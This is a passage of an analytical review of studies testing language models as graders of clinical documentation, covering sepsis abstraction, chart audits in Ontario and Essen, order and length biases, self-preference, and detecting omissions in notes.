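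No other hospital appears to have published a test of the UC San Diego system. The closest work comes from southeast Michigan. *Development and validation of an algorithm to identify severe sepsis onset* (Homayouni, Morrell and colleagues, 2026) compared an algorithm with 2,030 manual abstractions, but only on time zero, the part on which people disagree most. On average, the algorithm dated the first documentation of infection 20 minutes earlier than the abstractors did, which made time zero significantly earlier too. Either could be right, since abstractors do overlook early notes. But an earlier time zero makes every deadline earlier, so if a hospital switched to the algorithm, some of its passes could become fails without any change in care.

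Language models have done well on a much larger scale at a simpler task, extracting symptoms without calculating deadlines or judging compliance. CIDRAP's *Study highlights potential use of artificial intelligence to aid in sepsis diagnosis* reports that researchers in Boston had a language model identify sepsis symptoms in the admission notes of over 93,000 people, and that it was as accurate as physicians working by hand.

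A hospital copying the UC San Diego system would have to adapt it if it didn't use Epic's records software. It would also have to update the system as the rules change. CMS has already issued the manual that follows the 2026 version, with new guidance on abstracting SEP-1, according to the eCQI Resource Center's *National Hospital Inpatient Quality Measures updated Specifications Manual*. Each revision can require changes to both the coded flowchart and the prompts, and the agreement measured under the old rules may not hold under the new ones.

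## A model auditor beside six emergency physicians

SEP-1 abstractors follow a flowchart, but in much clinical auditing a physician reads a colleague's chart and decides whether the notes are good enough. In a pilot study published in the *Canadian Journal of Emergency Medicine* in July 2026, language models and six physicians did this kind of review. The physicians disagreed widely, and the model disagreed with them no more than they did with each other. In many studies of model graders, researchers now take a result like this as a sign that the model can do the reviewer's work.

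### Seventeen simulated charts

Mohajerani, Mohajerani and colleagues (2026), in *Automated quality assurance for emergency department documentation*, built an auditor from commercial language models and customised it to the peer-review standards of the College of Physicians and Surgeons of Ontario (CPSO), which regulates the province's doctors. They tested it on 17 simulated charts of varying quality for emergency patients with chest pain. The auditor, six community emergency physicians and the case writers each reviewed the charts independently, rating nine dimensions on a three-point scale.

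| | Between human reviewers | Between model and human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score (concordance) | 0.28 to 0.86 | 0.85, against the average human score |
| Pass or fail (kappa) | −0.12 to 0.68 | 0.27 to 0.85 |

The best model, a version of Claude Sonnet 4 customised with the guidelines, achieved the 0.85 for the overall score. Its scores typically differed from the average human score by 0.25 points (the root mean square error), on a scale that spans only two points. The auditor's pass-or-fail judgments matched those of human reviewers on 11 to 16 of the 17 charts (65% to 94%). At least one pair of human reviewers agreed slightly less often than chance would predict.

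Mohajerani and colleagues conclude that the auditor's agreement was within the range they saw among a small group of "uncalibrated" reviewers. They suggest that an automated auditor may be more consistent than people and could process many charts in near real time.

### The case for a model within the human range

A single reviewer often decides whether a chart passes. If two qualified physicians would often disagree about a chart, the verdict already depends on who reads it. A model that disagrees with physicians no more than they disagree with each other would not make this worse, and it could make audits fairer because the same grader would read every chart. Rejecting such a model for being imperfect would hold it to a standard that current reviewers do not meet.

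Lower cost is another reason to use models. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared models with seven physicians at grading summaries of patients' records. A physician took about ten minutes per summary, at an estimated cost of $50, while the best model took 22 seconds and cost 5 cents. At that price, a hospital could audit every chart instead of a sample.

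Models can also agree closely with physicians when the criteria are explicit. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a model sorted an AI system's answers to surgical patients into four categories. It matched the physicians' reference classifications 93.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.852.

However, falling within the human range is a weak requirement when the range is wide. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians sorted 30 written cases into three levels of heart risk, and their kappas with the agreed answers ranged from 0.15 to 0.93. A model with a kappa of 0.2 would fall within that range but be nearly useless. Adding reviewers can widen the range but never narrow it, so one careless physician makes the test easier for every model to pass.

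Six physicians form 15 pairs with each other but only six with a model, and a larger set of pairs tends to include more extreme kappas. This could explain why the lowest kappa in the pilot was between two people, but not why the highest was between a person and a model.

Counting scores within one point of each other as agreement can also make the test easier, although one point can separate a pass from a fail in an audit. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) reports that a panel of models scored within one point of clinicians 79% to 93% of the time, compared with 63% to 93% for clinicians with each other.

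### Agreement with an average

In the pilot, the physicians' concordance of 0.28 to 0.86 compares individuals with each other, while the model's 0.85 compares it with the physicians' average. An average is easier to match because individual differences partly cancel out. If one physician is harsh and another is lenient, their concordance with each other will be low, but a model that scores between them will be close to their average.

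The signal-and-noise reasoning behind the Spearman–Brown formula also gives the size of this advantage. If any two physicians have a correlation of r and their errors are independent, a further physician of the same standard would correlate with the average of k physicians as follows:

correlation with the average = r / √(r + (1 − r) / k)

With six physicians and r set to 0.57, the midpoint of the pilot's human range, the formula gives 0.71. A seventh physician, no better than the others, would therefore score 0.57 against a typical colleague but 0.71 against the average of the six. By the same reasoning, the model's 0.85 against the average corresponds to about 0.68 against a typical individual.

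The model still outperforms a typical physician, but by 0.11 instead of the raw difference of 0.28. Its lead would disappear only if the typical correlation between physicians were 0.76 or higher. This calculation is rough because it treats concordance as ordinary correlation and uses the midpoint of a range, which may not be the typical value.

The pass-or-fail kappas don't have this problem if each compares the model with a single reviewer, and they also favour the model. They are better evidence for parity than the 0.85 concordance.

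### One chart in seventeen

With only 17 charts, even a large difference in kappa can depend on a single verdict. A kappa of 0.85 is possible only if the model and the reviewer disagreed about one chart. The figure would fit if one of them gave the less common verdict to four charts and the other gave it to the same four plus one more. With that split, a different verdict from either on one of the charts they agreed about would have lowered kappa to between 0.67 and 0.72, compared with 0.68 for the best pair of human reviewers.

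The percentages are just as uncertain. The exact 95% confidence interval is 71% to nearly 100% for 16 matches in 17, and 38% to 86% for 11 in 17. These intervals overlap, so the auditor's highest and lowest agreement with reviewers might reflect the same underlying rate. The usual approximation for a correlation gives an interval of about 0.62 to 0.94 for the concordance of 0.85.

That interval also does not account for how the model was chosen. Mohajerani and colleagues tested more than one model, and 0.85 is the correlation for the one that did best on these charts. Suppose five models would each correlate at 0.75 with the average physician over a very large number of charts. If their errors were independent, the highest of their five correlations on 17 charts would be about 0.86 on average. Real models make some of the same errors on the same charts, so the effect would be smaller, but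 measuring how much of the 0.85 was luck would require testing the model on new charts.

Croxford and colleagues also selected the best of 26 combinations of models and methods, but their result is less likely to be due to luck. OpenAI's o3-mini had the two highest scores, one with worked examples in its prompt and one without, and it also scored highest on a second set of summaries from a different hospital database.

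### Trained assessors and other panels

Mohajerani and colleagues call their reviewers uncalibrated, meaning that the physicians had not practised together to align their standards. The model had been customised to the College's standards, so the study compares a prepared model with relatively unprepared people. It may not show how the model would compare with Ontario's actual peer assessors.

The College screens and trains those assessors, according to CPSO's *Peer and Practice Assessment*. After reading the charts, an assessor talks with the physician for 30 to 60 minutes, a discussion CPSO calls "invaluable" for understanding the patient's story. The assessor then writes a report, and a committee decides the outcome. The pilot tested only the chart reading. Most physicians pass the real assessment, so an automated auditor would have to find a few poor charts among many good ones.

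Calibration would probably narrow the range of human disagreement, but perhaps not by much. The Geisinger reviewers, who used a detailed manual, reached 98% agreement, but the British reviewers of hospital deaths remained unreliable after a day and a half of training. In a study of written consultations, described below, three physicians held a calibration session first, and one pair still had a kappa of only 0.34.

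How good a model grader appears can depend heavily on which reviewers it is compared with. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compares a model's scores for 1,600 news summaries with ratings from experts and from crowdworkers (people paid for small online tasks). The model's scores had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers' average, depending on the quality being rated. Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with those of the others, so the crowdworkers weren't answering at random. They were apparently responding to something different from the experts, and the experts' ratings predicted theirs no better than the model's did.

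Reviewers who agree with each other may still be measuring the wrong thing. Six emergency physicians are much better qualified than crowdworkers to review a chest pain chart, but a panel of trained assessors could apply a different standard from the physicians'.

### Similar results on other clinical text

Several larger or better-known studies report that models agree with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with each other. Croxford and colleagues used PDSQI-9, a nine-part rubric for summaries of medical records, and tested their graders on 40 summaries. In *MedHELM*, a set of 35 medical tests for language models, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) had a jury of three models rate answers for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and checked the jury against clinicians on 56 answers.

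HealthBench is a collection of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports HealthBench's agreement figures as macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each possible verdict.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Model Response Concordance with Human Specialist Responses* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) covers 40 eConsults, in which a physician asks a specialist for written advice. Three physicians and several models judged whether an AI system's advice agreed with the specialist's. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a model, a senior ophthalmologist and a trainee rated 640 AI answers to eye questions.

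| Study | Measure | Model with clinicians | Clinicians with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croxford and colleagues | Intraclass correlation | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Bedi and colleagues | Intraclass correlation | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| HealthBench, reported by Li and colleagues | Macro F1 | 0.57 to 0.71 | 0.57 to 0.73 |
| Wu and colleagues, best model | Kappa | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.34 to 0.59 |
| *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, accuracy | Kappa | 0.75 to 0.79 | 0.66 |
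| The same, completeness | Kappa | 0.44 to 0.47 | 0.57 |

The eConsult and ophthalmology rows are the fairest comparisons because both columns compare individuals with individuals. In the eConsult study, the best model agreed with each physician better than physicians usually agreed with each other. Wu and colleagues understate this by comparing the model's agreement with the physicians' majority vote (kappa 0.75) to each physician's agreement with the same vote (0.69 to 0.90). Each physician's vote helped decide the majority, which raises the physicians' scores. Three physicians who voted by coin toss would each match their own majority 75% of the time, for a kappa of 0.5.

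In the ophthalmology study, the model agreed with the two doctors more than they agreed with each other on accuracy, but less on completeness. The completeness result is more relevant to chart review, because an audit of documentation depends heavily on completeness.

MedHELM's headline result is much weaker than it appears. The jury's 0.47 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.69. It also compares the jury's average with the clinicians' average, while the 0.43 comes from pairs of individual clinicians. On the clinical notes alone, the jury scored 0.31 and the clinicians 0.46. Beating 0.43 doesn't show that the jury can stand in for a clinician, because BERTScore, which only measures how similar an answer's wording and meaning are to a reference text, scored 0.44 overall.

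The two PDSQI-9 figures aren't directly comparable. The physicians' 0.87 comes from an earlier study of agreement within the panel, while the 0.82 is the combined reliability of two medians, one from seven physicians and one from seven runs of o3-mini. Reversing the Spearman–Brown formula gives about 0.69 for the agreement between those two medians, close to the Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68 that Croxford and colleagues also report.

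The study's intraclass correlation measures consistency, so it does not penalise a grader for being lenient. The model's scores typically equalled the physicians' or exceeded them by one point out of five. An auditor this lenient could rank charts well and still pass some that physicians would fail.

Croxford and colleagues tested substitution by replacing each physician on the panel with the model in turn, then adding the model as an eighth reviewer. They found no significant change in the panel's reliability. This supports using a model as one reviewer among several, but it is weaker support for using the model alone, since changing one of seven reviewers would rarely alter the panel's reliability by much. A formal test would also need a limit, chosen beforehand, on the acceptable loss of reliability.

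In all the studies in the table, models graded text written by other models. Clinicians' notes have different faults, such as copied passages and unexplained abbreviations, so models that match human reviewers on AI-written text may not match them on these notes.

Lutz, Teigman and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Anchored Evaluation of Large Language Model Disposition Recommendations for ED Chest Pain*, asked models where patients with chest pain should go next. No version agreed with physicians nearly as closely as the physicians agreed with each other. Giving the models the hospital's own policy improved their agreement, but the remaining errors switched from too much care to too little, mainly because the models used an observation pathway that the hospital didn't have.

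In *Emergency Department Revisit Quality Review Screening* (2026), clinicians and GPT-4 decided which of 99 pairs of diagnoses from patients who had returned to hospital needed further review. GPT-4 flagged 94% of the pairs, 4.4 to 13.3 times as many as the clinicians, which implies that the clinicians flagged between about 7% and 21%. Their rates differed threefold, but GPT-4's was still far above the highest of theirs. Its prompt had received little tuning, and GPT-4 is an old model, so a current one might do much better.

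### Charts on which everyone agrees

The most serious objection to the parity argument is that an overall average can hide a model's mistakes on the clear cases. If two reviewers disagree about whether a chart passes, any third verdict must match one of them, so even a coin toss would look as good as a person on such charts. A model's mistakes show up only on charts where people agree.

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, found this pattern in data unrelated to medicine. Five people had judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, a task somewhat like deciding whether a note supports a claim. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for one of their datasets, with Claude 3 Sonnet as the grader:

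| Sentence pairs | People with each other | Model with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed (58% of pairs) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agreed (25%) | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer agreed (16%) | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The model seemed to match human performance overall, but it disagreed with the unanimous verdict on 11% of the pairs in the second row and on 20% of such pairs in another dataset. Its apparent advantage came from the pairs that people found ambiguous. Later models may make fewer mistakes on the unanimous pairs, but overall agreement would still be a poor way to measure this.

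Elangovan and colleagues add that human errors tend to be random, while machine errors tend to be systematic. A physician who overlooks something on one chart may notice it on the next, but a model that misunderstands a standard could fail every chart it applies to. In that case, the greater consistency that Mohajerani and colleagues hope for would make the damage worse.

Models can also make mistakes that people don't. In the study of heart risk, five of eleven models matched or beat the clinicians' pooled kappa of 0.52. Yet several models misclassified at least one patient by two risk levels, for example as high instead of low, which none of the eight clinicians did.

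The model and its usual checks may both miss some errors. Li and colleagues warn that a model grading text from a similar model may have the same gaps in knowledge, and that high agreement could reflect either accurate grading or shared ignorance. Of the 49 health-care studies they reviewed, 13 involved no human experts and 36 did not test for bias.

The people who wrote the Canadian charts could provide a better check than the average reviewer, because they presumably knew which faults they had put in. The model's overall concordance could still be 0.85 even if it passed a chart with a serious planted fault that all six physicians had caught.

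## Replacing expert panels with model graders in a German hospital

A model can agree fairly well with an expert panel on average and still change many individual decisions if it replaces the panel. In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) counted those changes at University Hospital Essen. They ran six models on German texts that experts had already rated, then compared the verdicts.

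European privacy law restricts sending patient records to outside companies, so the team tested only open-weight models, which a hospital can download and run on its own computers. The six models were OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Google's medically trained MedGemma, Mistral's Magistral and three versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.

### Three kinds of verdict

The texts formed four datasets from three earlier studies, in which the experts had worked independently:

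| Texts | Verdict | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| 105 summaries of radiology, pathology and surgery reports | Scores on seven criteria | 3 or 4 clinicians per summary |
| 97 summaries of nursing records | Scores on eight criteria, and yes or no on two about stigmatising language | At least 4 per summary |
| 35 pairs of discharge summaries, one human-written and one model-written | The better text, or a tie, on five criteria | 4 clinicians |
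| 710 sections of letters explaining cancer findings to patients | Whether the section contains an error | 2 oncologists |

The last format is closest to a compliance audit. Pakull and colleagues counted a section as faulty if either oncologist had marked a major or critical error in it. Language models wrote everything except the human-written half of the discharge summaries, so the study provides little evidence of how well model graders would assess clinicians' own notes.

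No model matched the experts in all three formats. On report summaries, every model's average error was significantly larger than the human benchmark of 0.53 points on a five-point scale. On nursing summaries, most models did about as well as the benchmark of 0.82. None reached the experts' 91% accuracy in paired choices, and the models found between 13% and 90% of the serious errors.

### Rules and examples in the prompt

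The team tried four set-ups. The first was a plain prompt containing the criteria as the experts had seen them on screen. The second added rules for applying each criterion, taken from the codebook used to train the experts. The third added examples of finished judgements instead of the rules. The fourth gave the plain prompt to three models and took their majority vote.

Compared with the plain prompt, the rules and the examples had these effects:

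| Format | Written rules | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Scores (average error) | Larger for all six models, by 0.015 to 0.25 points | Smaller for most models, significantly for three (by 0.055 to 0.08 points), and slightly larger for one |
| Paired choices (accuracy) | Up 9.6 percentage points for Magistral, down 2.9 to 7.0 for three others | Up for all six, significantly for two (by 10.1 and 14.2 percentage points) |
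| Pass or fail (serious errors found) | Up 7.5 to 10.2 percentage points for four models, down 9.8 for MedGemma | From 16.7 percentage points up to 14.8 down |

(The paper gives the changes in scoring error as percentage points, which presumably means hundredths of a point on the scale.)

No set-up improved any model's performance on all three formats. For the standard version of the largest Qwen3 model, examples raised accuracy in paired choices by 10.1 points but cut the share of serious errors it found by 14.8 points. Rules lowered its paired-choice accuracy by 7.0 points but raised the share of serious errors it found by 10.2 points. A hospital that calibrated its prompt on one format could therefore make the same model worse at another.

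The improvement in finding errors is also less clear than it looks, because a model can find more errors by flagging more sections. The majority vote, which helped in other studies, brought no measurable gain.

### Why rules might make scoring worse

Oddly, the codebook made the models agree less with experts who had trained with it. Pakull and colleagues suggest that a model has already learned what words such as "accurate" and "succinct" mean from its training. Written rules replace that meaning with a definition the model must apply while grading, whereas examples refine it.

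They did not test this explanation. A study could do so by giving the criteria neutral names, such as "criterion A". If the rules do harm by overriding familiar meanings, they should do less harm when the names have no familiar meaning.

Another possibility is that the experts did not follow the codebook literally. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), one criterion for chatbot replies was whether they made good use of a given fact. Human raters marked the criterion as met in all 18 cases where there was no fact to use, while one automated grader marked it as unmet in 16. If the Essen experts had similar unwritten habits, a model that applied the rules strictly would agree with them less, and examples would raise agreement by showing it those habits. In that case, the model with the rules might be the better auditor, even though it agreed less with the panel.

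Length and complexity could also matter. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) found that representative examples and added context tended to raise models' agreement with people, while more complex rubrics tended to lower it. The effects varied by model. On one essay task, using more context, three examples and a separate call for each criterion improved GPT-4o's agreement with human scores on all five criteria but brought Llama 3.1 no significant gain on any of them.

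Detailed rules have helped in other settings. The review *Artificial Authority* describes a study in which four models rated the relationship between counsellor and client in 859 online therapy sessions. Detailed guidelines raised the average correlation with human ratings by about 24%, although the best set-up reached only about 0.50. "Relationship" is vaguer than "succinct", so a definition may have helped the models more.

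Newer models have not made rule-writing more dependable. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, on news summaries, medical conversations and chatbot dialogue. They had Opus clarify the rubric clauses on which the models disagreed most, adding examples where suitable ones existed. The models then agreed more with each other on news summaries (Krippendorff's alpha rose by 0.069). Their agreement with people did not measurably improve on any of the three datasets, and it may have fallen slightly on medical conversations. Clarifying a rubric until several models agree may therefore bring their verdicts no closer to those of human reviewers.

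### When the order of two texts decides the verdict

To test for order bias, Pakull and colleagues showed the models each pair of discharge summaries twice, with the order reversed the second time. Depending on the model, 17% to 34% of choices flipped.

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* that reversing the order of two texts cannot change which is better, so if the verdict flips, at least one of the two verdicts must be wrong. Half the flip rate is therefore a minimum error rate, whatever the right answers are. For the Essen models, that minimum is about 9% to 17% of all paired verdicts.

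Some of these flips were probably random, since the models' choices also varied between runs with identical prompts, but the models also tended to choose whichever text came first. Random flips would go equally in both directions, but every model was less accurate when the human-written summary, which the experts usually preferred, came second. MedGemma's accuracy fell from 54% to 30% and Magistral's from 52% to 33%, while gpt-oss's fell by only 2 percentage points.

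Which position a model grader favours can depend on the layout of the prompt. Zarei and colleagues had four models compare news summaries of nearly equal length, and the models changed their choice in 24% to 53% of comparisons when the summaries swapped places. In seven of eight combinations of model and layout, the model favoured the summary printed next to the original article. These reversals fell by 44% to 65% when the models could answer "equal" and had to reflect on each criterion before choosing.

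Larger proprietary models tend to show less overall preference for the first or second answer, but reversing the order can still change their individual verdicts. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models on pairs of chatbot answers. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the first answer almost exactly half the time, while GPT-5.4 was 8 percentage points away from an even split. Gemini 2.5 Flash was 12.5 points away, although its verdicts were almost the same on every run. A model can have an even split and still change many verdicts, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), where models compared chatbot answers containing adverts, reversing the order changed 20% to 47% of Opus 4.6's verdicts, depending on the question and on how the adverts were presented.

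This order bias matters more when a hospital compares two documentation tools than in a claim audit, where the grader judges one record at a time.

### Generous scores for accuracy and brevity

For scoring, the closest match to the experts was gpt-oss with examples in its prompt. Its errors mostly ran in one direction on each criterion. This table shows how far its average score was above or below the experts':

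| Criterion | Report summaries | Nursing summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensible | +0.88 | +0.32 |
| Accurate | +0.66 | +0.56 |
| Organised | +0.29 | +0.53 |
| Useful | +0.54 | −0.21 |
| Thorough | −0.48 | −1.05 |

The largest gap was for "succinct" on report summaries, where gpt-oss scored 1.31 points too high on average and overrated nearly every summary. Pakull and colleagues link this to the known tendency of models to give long texts higher scores, which would lead them to rate wordy summaries as succinct.

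*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) also supports this. In the study, five models and six clinicians rated answers to questions from community health workers in Rwanda. For each standard deviation of extra length, the odds of a higher score rose by a factor of 3.4 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.6 with Claude Opus 4.1 and 2.0 with gpt-oss. For the clinicians and GPT-5, the factor was only 1.2. All the models except GPT-5 were also too lenient about irrelevant content.

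A preference for length does not obviously explain the high accuracy scores, which are more dangerous. If a hospital released only summaries scoring at least 4 for accuracy, and the grader scored them two thirds of a point too high, the hospital would release some that the experts would have held back.

Common agreement statistics can hide a grader's consistent tendency to score too high or too low. Pakull and colleagues used AC2, a version of AC1 for ordered scores, with quadratic weights. With these weights, a grader that scores every text one point too high on a five-point scale still gets 94% agreement (1 − 1²/4²) before the correction for chance. The intraclass correlation that Croxford and colleagues used for English summaries has the same weakness.

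### Texts on which the experts were unanimous

Pakull and colleagues also sorted the texts by how much the experts agreed. In the scoring tasks, the models' scores differed most from the experts' when the experts were unanimous. This seems worrying, because unanimous cases should be the easiest to score correctly.

Part of the pattern comes from the measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares the distribution of the experts' scores with the distribution of the model's scores, and runs from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they don't overlap. Suppose four experts all give a summary 5 and the model gives it 4 on every run. The divergence is then 1. If two of the experts had given 4 instead, the divergence would be only 0.31. The model is within one point of every expert in both cases, but the divergence is much higher when the experts agree with each other.

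The average error in points, however, fell slightly as the experts' agreement rose. On the unanimous texts, the models' scores were a little closer to the panel's middle score, though they often still did not match it.

Pakull and colleagues think the models tended to give average scores even when the experts gave very high or very low ones. A consistent bias would have a similar effect. Adding a point to every score puts the model's scores outside the experts' range when the experts all agree, but often keeps them within it when the experts disagree. Since gpt-oss overrated most criteria, this bias probably explains some of the divergence.

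In paired choices, the models diverged most where the experts were split, because the experts sometimes called a tie and the models rarely did.

### What changes when a model replaces the panel

For the substitution analysis, Pakull and colleagues chose one well-performing grader for each format and compared its verdicts with the panel's consensus:

| Format | Grader | Effect of the substitution | 95% confidence interval |
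|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | gpt-oss with examples | 57.2% of ratings changed | 48.5% to 64.8% |
| Paired choices | gpt-oss with examples | 41.7% of winners changed | 26.9% to 58.4% |
| Pass or fail | Largest standard Qwen3 with rules | 10% of serious errors missed | 5% to 18% |

The team chose these graders for their results on the same texts, so they would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

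The 57.2% is hard to interpret without a human comparison, which the analysis does not include. The analysis counts any difference as a change, even a 4 in place of a 5. If the benchmark of 0.53 points is a typical expert's distance from the panel, and most differences were a single point, replacing the panel with one expert would have changed about half of the ratings on report summaries. The more serious problem is that the model's changes were mostly in one direction, so they would not cancel out in a hospital's average scores as random differences largely would.

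The paired choices covered 35 pairs on five criteria, or 175 verdicts, and the reported percentages correspond to these counts:

| Preferred summary | Experts | gpt-oss with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 148 (84.6%) | 116 (66.3%) |
| Tie | 14 (8.0%) | 0 |
| Model-written | 13 (7.4%) | 59 (33.7%) |

Replacing the expert panel with model graders changed the winner on clinical utility for 19 of the 35 pairs. Human-written summaries would still have beaten model-written ones, but by 2 to 1 instead of 11 to 1.

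In the pass-or-fail format, the grader found 90% of serious errors but agreed with the oncologists less than in any other set-up, with an AC1 of 0.517. Pakull and colleagues attribute the low agreement to a high rate of false alarms. If the AC1 refers to the same set of serious errors, the two figures imply that the grader flagged roughly a third of the sound sections, whether 5% or 20% of all sections were faulty.

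Suppose 90 of the 710 sections contained a serious error. The grader would miss 9 of them and flag the other 81, along with about 200 of the 620 sound sections. An oncologist who checked only the flagged sections would read about 280 instead of 710, and would find a serious error in fewer than a third of them. The saving could be worthwhile if the hospital can accept the missed errors. Without the oncologist, the hospital would hold back about 200 sound sections.

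With the same rules, the reasoning version of this Qwen3 model, which works through a problem before answering, raised fewer false alarms per error found, but it found only 62% of the serious errors.

The 10% miss rate also lacks a human comparison. A section was considered faulty if either oncologist marked a serious error in it, so any serious error that only one of them marked counts as a miss for the other. A single oncologist might therefore have missed more than the model did.

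### Do model graders prefer model-written text?

Pakull and colleagues conclude that every model favoured model-written summaries over human-written ones. They base this largely on how the models changed their choices when the order of the summaries was reversed. MedGemma switched to the model-written summary in 32% of cases and to the human-written one in 2%, and the other models showed a smaller imbalance in the same direction.

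This test appears to measure order bias a second time. A grader that always preferred model-written text would never switch, but one that always picked the first text would switch from the human-written summary to the model-written one when the model-written one was moved to first place, and this would count as a switch towards the model.

The substitution figures are not clear evidence either. The table's totals are consistent with 73 changed verdicts (41.7% of 175) only if gpt-oss switched 46 to 52 verdicts from the human-written summary to the model-written one and 7 to 13 the other way. It reversed about a third of the experts' verdicts for the human text and more than half of their 13 verdicts for the model text. A steady preference for model-written text would not have changed those 13. gpt-oss seems mainly to have predicted the experts' preferences poorly.

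MedGemma and Magistral may have mildly preferred the non-human text. The experts usually chose the human text, and the two models matched them about 42% of the time, averaged over both orders of each pair, which is slightly less than chance.

The experts may also have been biased, in favour of human-written summaries. One of the five criteria was whether a summary was human-written, and the experts agreed with each other more on this than on any other criterion, so they could evidently recognise the human texts. In the Rwandan study, clinicians favoured other clinicians' answers more strongly than any model favoured its own family's answers, although the clinicians' answers may also have been better.

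Evidence that models favour their own writing is much stronger. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising physicians and then rank all eight answers to each question. To separate bias from quality, they compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average and by 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol.

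The models were not told who had written each answer. Revealing the names reduced the bias slightly, and removing the rubric made little difference. Ansari and colleagues therefore suspect that models respond to a familiar style. In Essen, one of the graders had also written the discharge summaries, but other graders switched to its summaries more often than it did, so self-preference was not the main cause of the flips.

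Ansari and colleagues also cite a study by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which models did favour AI-written clinical answers over human ones, apparently because of the AI answers' length and language. Some long answers scored well even when paired with unrelated questions. A hospital that uses one model to write notes and the same model to audit them should therefore expect inflated scores.

### Newer models and other languages

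No published study appears to have repeated the Essen substitution analysis with leading proprietary models. The nearest evidence suggests these models can be closer to experts but are still uneven.

In the Rwandan study, Claude Opus 4.1 matched the clinicians' scores on only 4 of 11 criteria, and a weighted panel of models matched them on 5. GPT-5 scored more harshly than the clinicians on 8 criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored more leniently on 8. Language models therefore don't always over-rate, and a hospital could reverse the direction of its errors by changing supplier.

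Language mattered less than the choice of model. When Williams and colleagues switched from English to Kinyarwanda, the gap with the clinicians grew clearly for GPT-5 and MedGemma and slightly for Claude, but shrank for gpt-oss. German has far more written text for models to learn from than Kinyarwanda, so language is unlikely to be the main reason for the Essen results.

A second German study, *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), supports that view. Ten physicians and nine models marked short answers to medical exam questions as correct or incorrect. On the 200 questions that all the physicians marked, Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.694 with their consensus, compared with 0.709 for a typical physician against the consensus of the other nine. The task was easier than the one in Essen because the graders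 only had to compare short texts with a reference answer they were given.

The same biases appeared there. Four of the five models that had also answered the questions marked their own answers correct 8 to 16 percentage points more often than models from other families did. The graders also rarely declined to give a verdict. Physicians could decline to mark an answer outside their expertise, and the typical physician did so for 3% of answers to the easiest questions and 14% of answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two models whose grading was closest to the physicians', gave a verdict on all 19,000 answers.

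## Whether model graders notice what a clinical note leaves out

Much of what auditors find is missing documentation. CMS attributes 77.17% of fiscal year 2025 improper payments in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to insufficient documentation. The share was 56.07% in the related programme for children. A grader that only checks whether a record's statements are correct would pass many such records, because everything in them may be true.

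Omissions are also a common fault of AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. In published audits of scribes, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) examined 565 notes by three commercial scribes and found that omissions made up only 23.1% of errors. Its strict review may explain part of the difference, because two models tried to refute every suspected error, and only 6.1% of suspected omissions were upheld, compared with 32.2% of suspected wrong doses.

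### Why a gap is hard to see

A reviewer can compare a false statement with the evidence, but to notice a missing statement, they have to know what the note should have included.

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) showed in *AbsenceBench* that language models have trouble identifying missing text even when they are given the original. They gave models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked which lines were missing. The best of the 14 models had an average F1 of 71.2%. When the researchers inserted foreign lines instead, three models found nearly all of them in poems and most of them in computer code. Those three models scored 56.9% lower on average on deletions than on insertions.

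Language models probably miss omissions because of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each piece of its input to other relevant pieces. A deleted line leaves no piece for the model to relate to the others. When Fu and colleagues put a marker wherever they had removed a line, scores rose by 35.7% on average. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers also showed where the lines were missing. Newer models may do better on this test, but an auditor's task is harder in one respect because there is no complete copy of the record for comparison.

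### Building notes with a known gap

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested graders on medical notes. They needed notes known to lack a particular fact, so they started from transcripts of simulated consultations, some with real clinicians and actors, and had a model list the facts each transcript established.

The clinicians' own notes for these consultations could not serve as the reference standard. A model compared 98 of them with their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note, most often a missing fact. Although the model was strict and some of the notes were deliberately brief, a grader scored against them would have been marked down for correct judgments.

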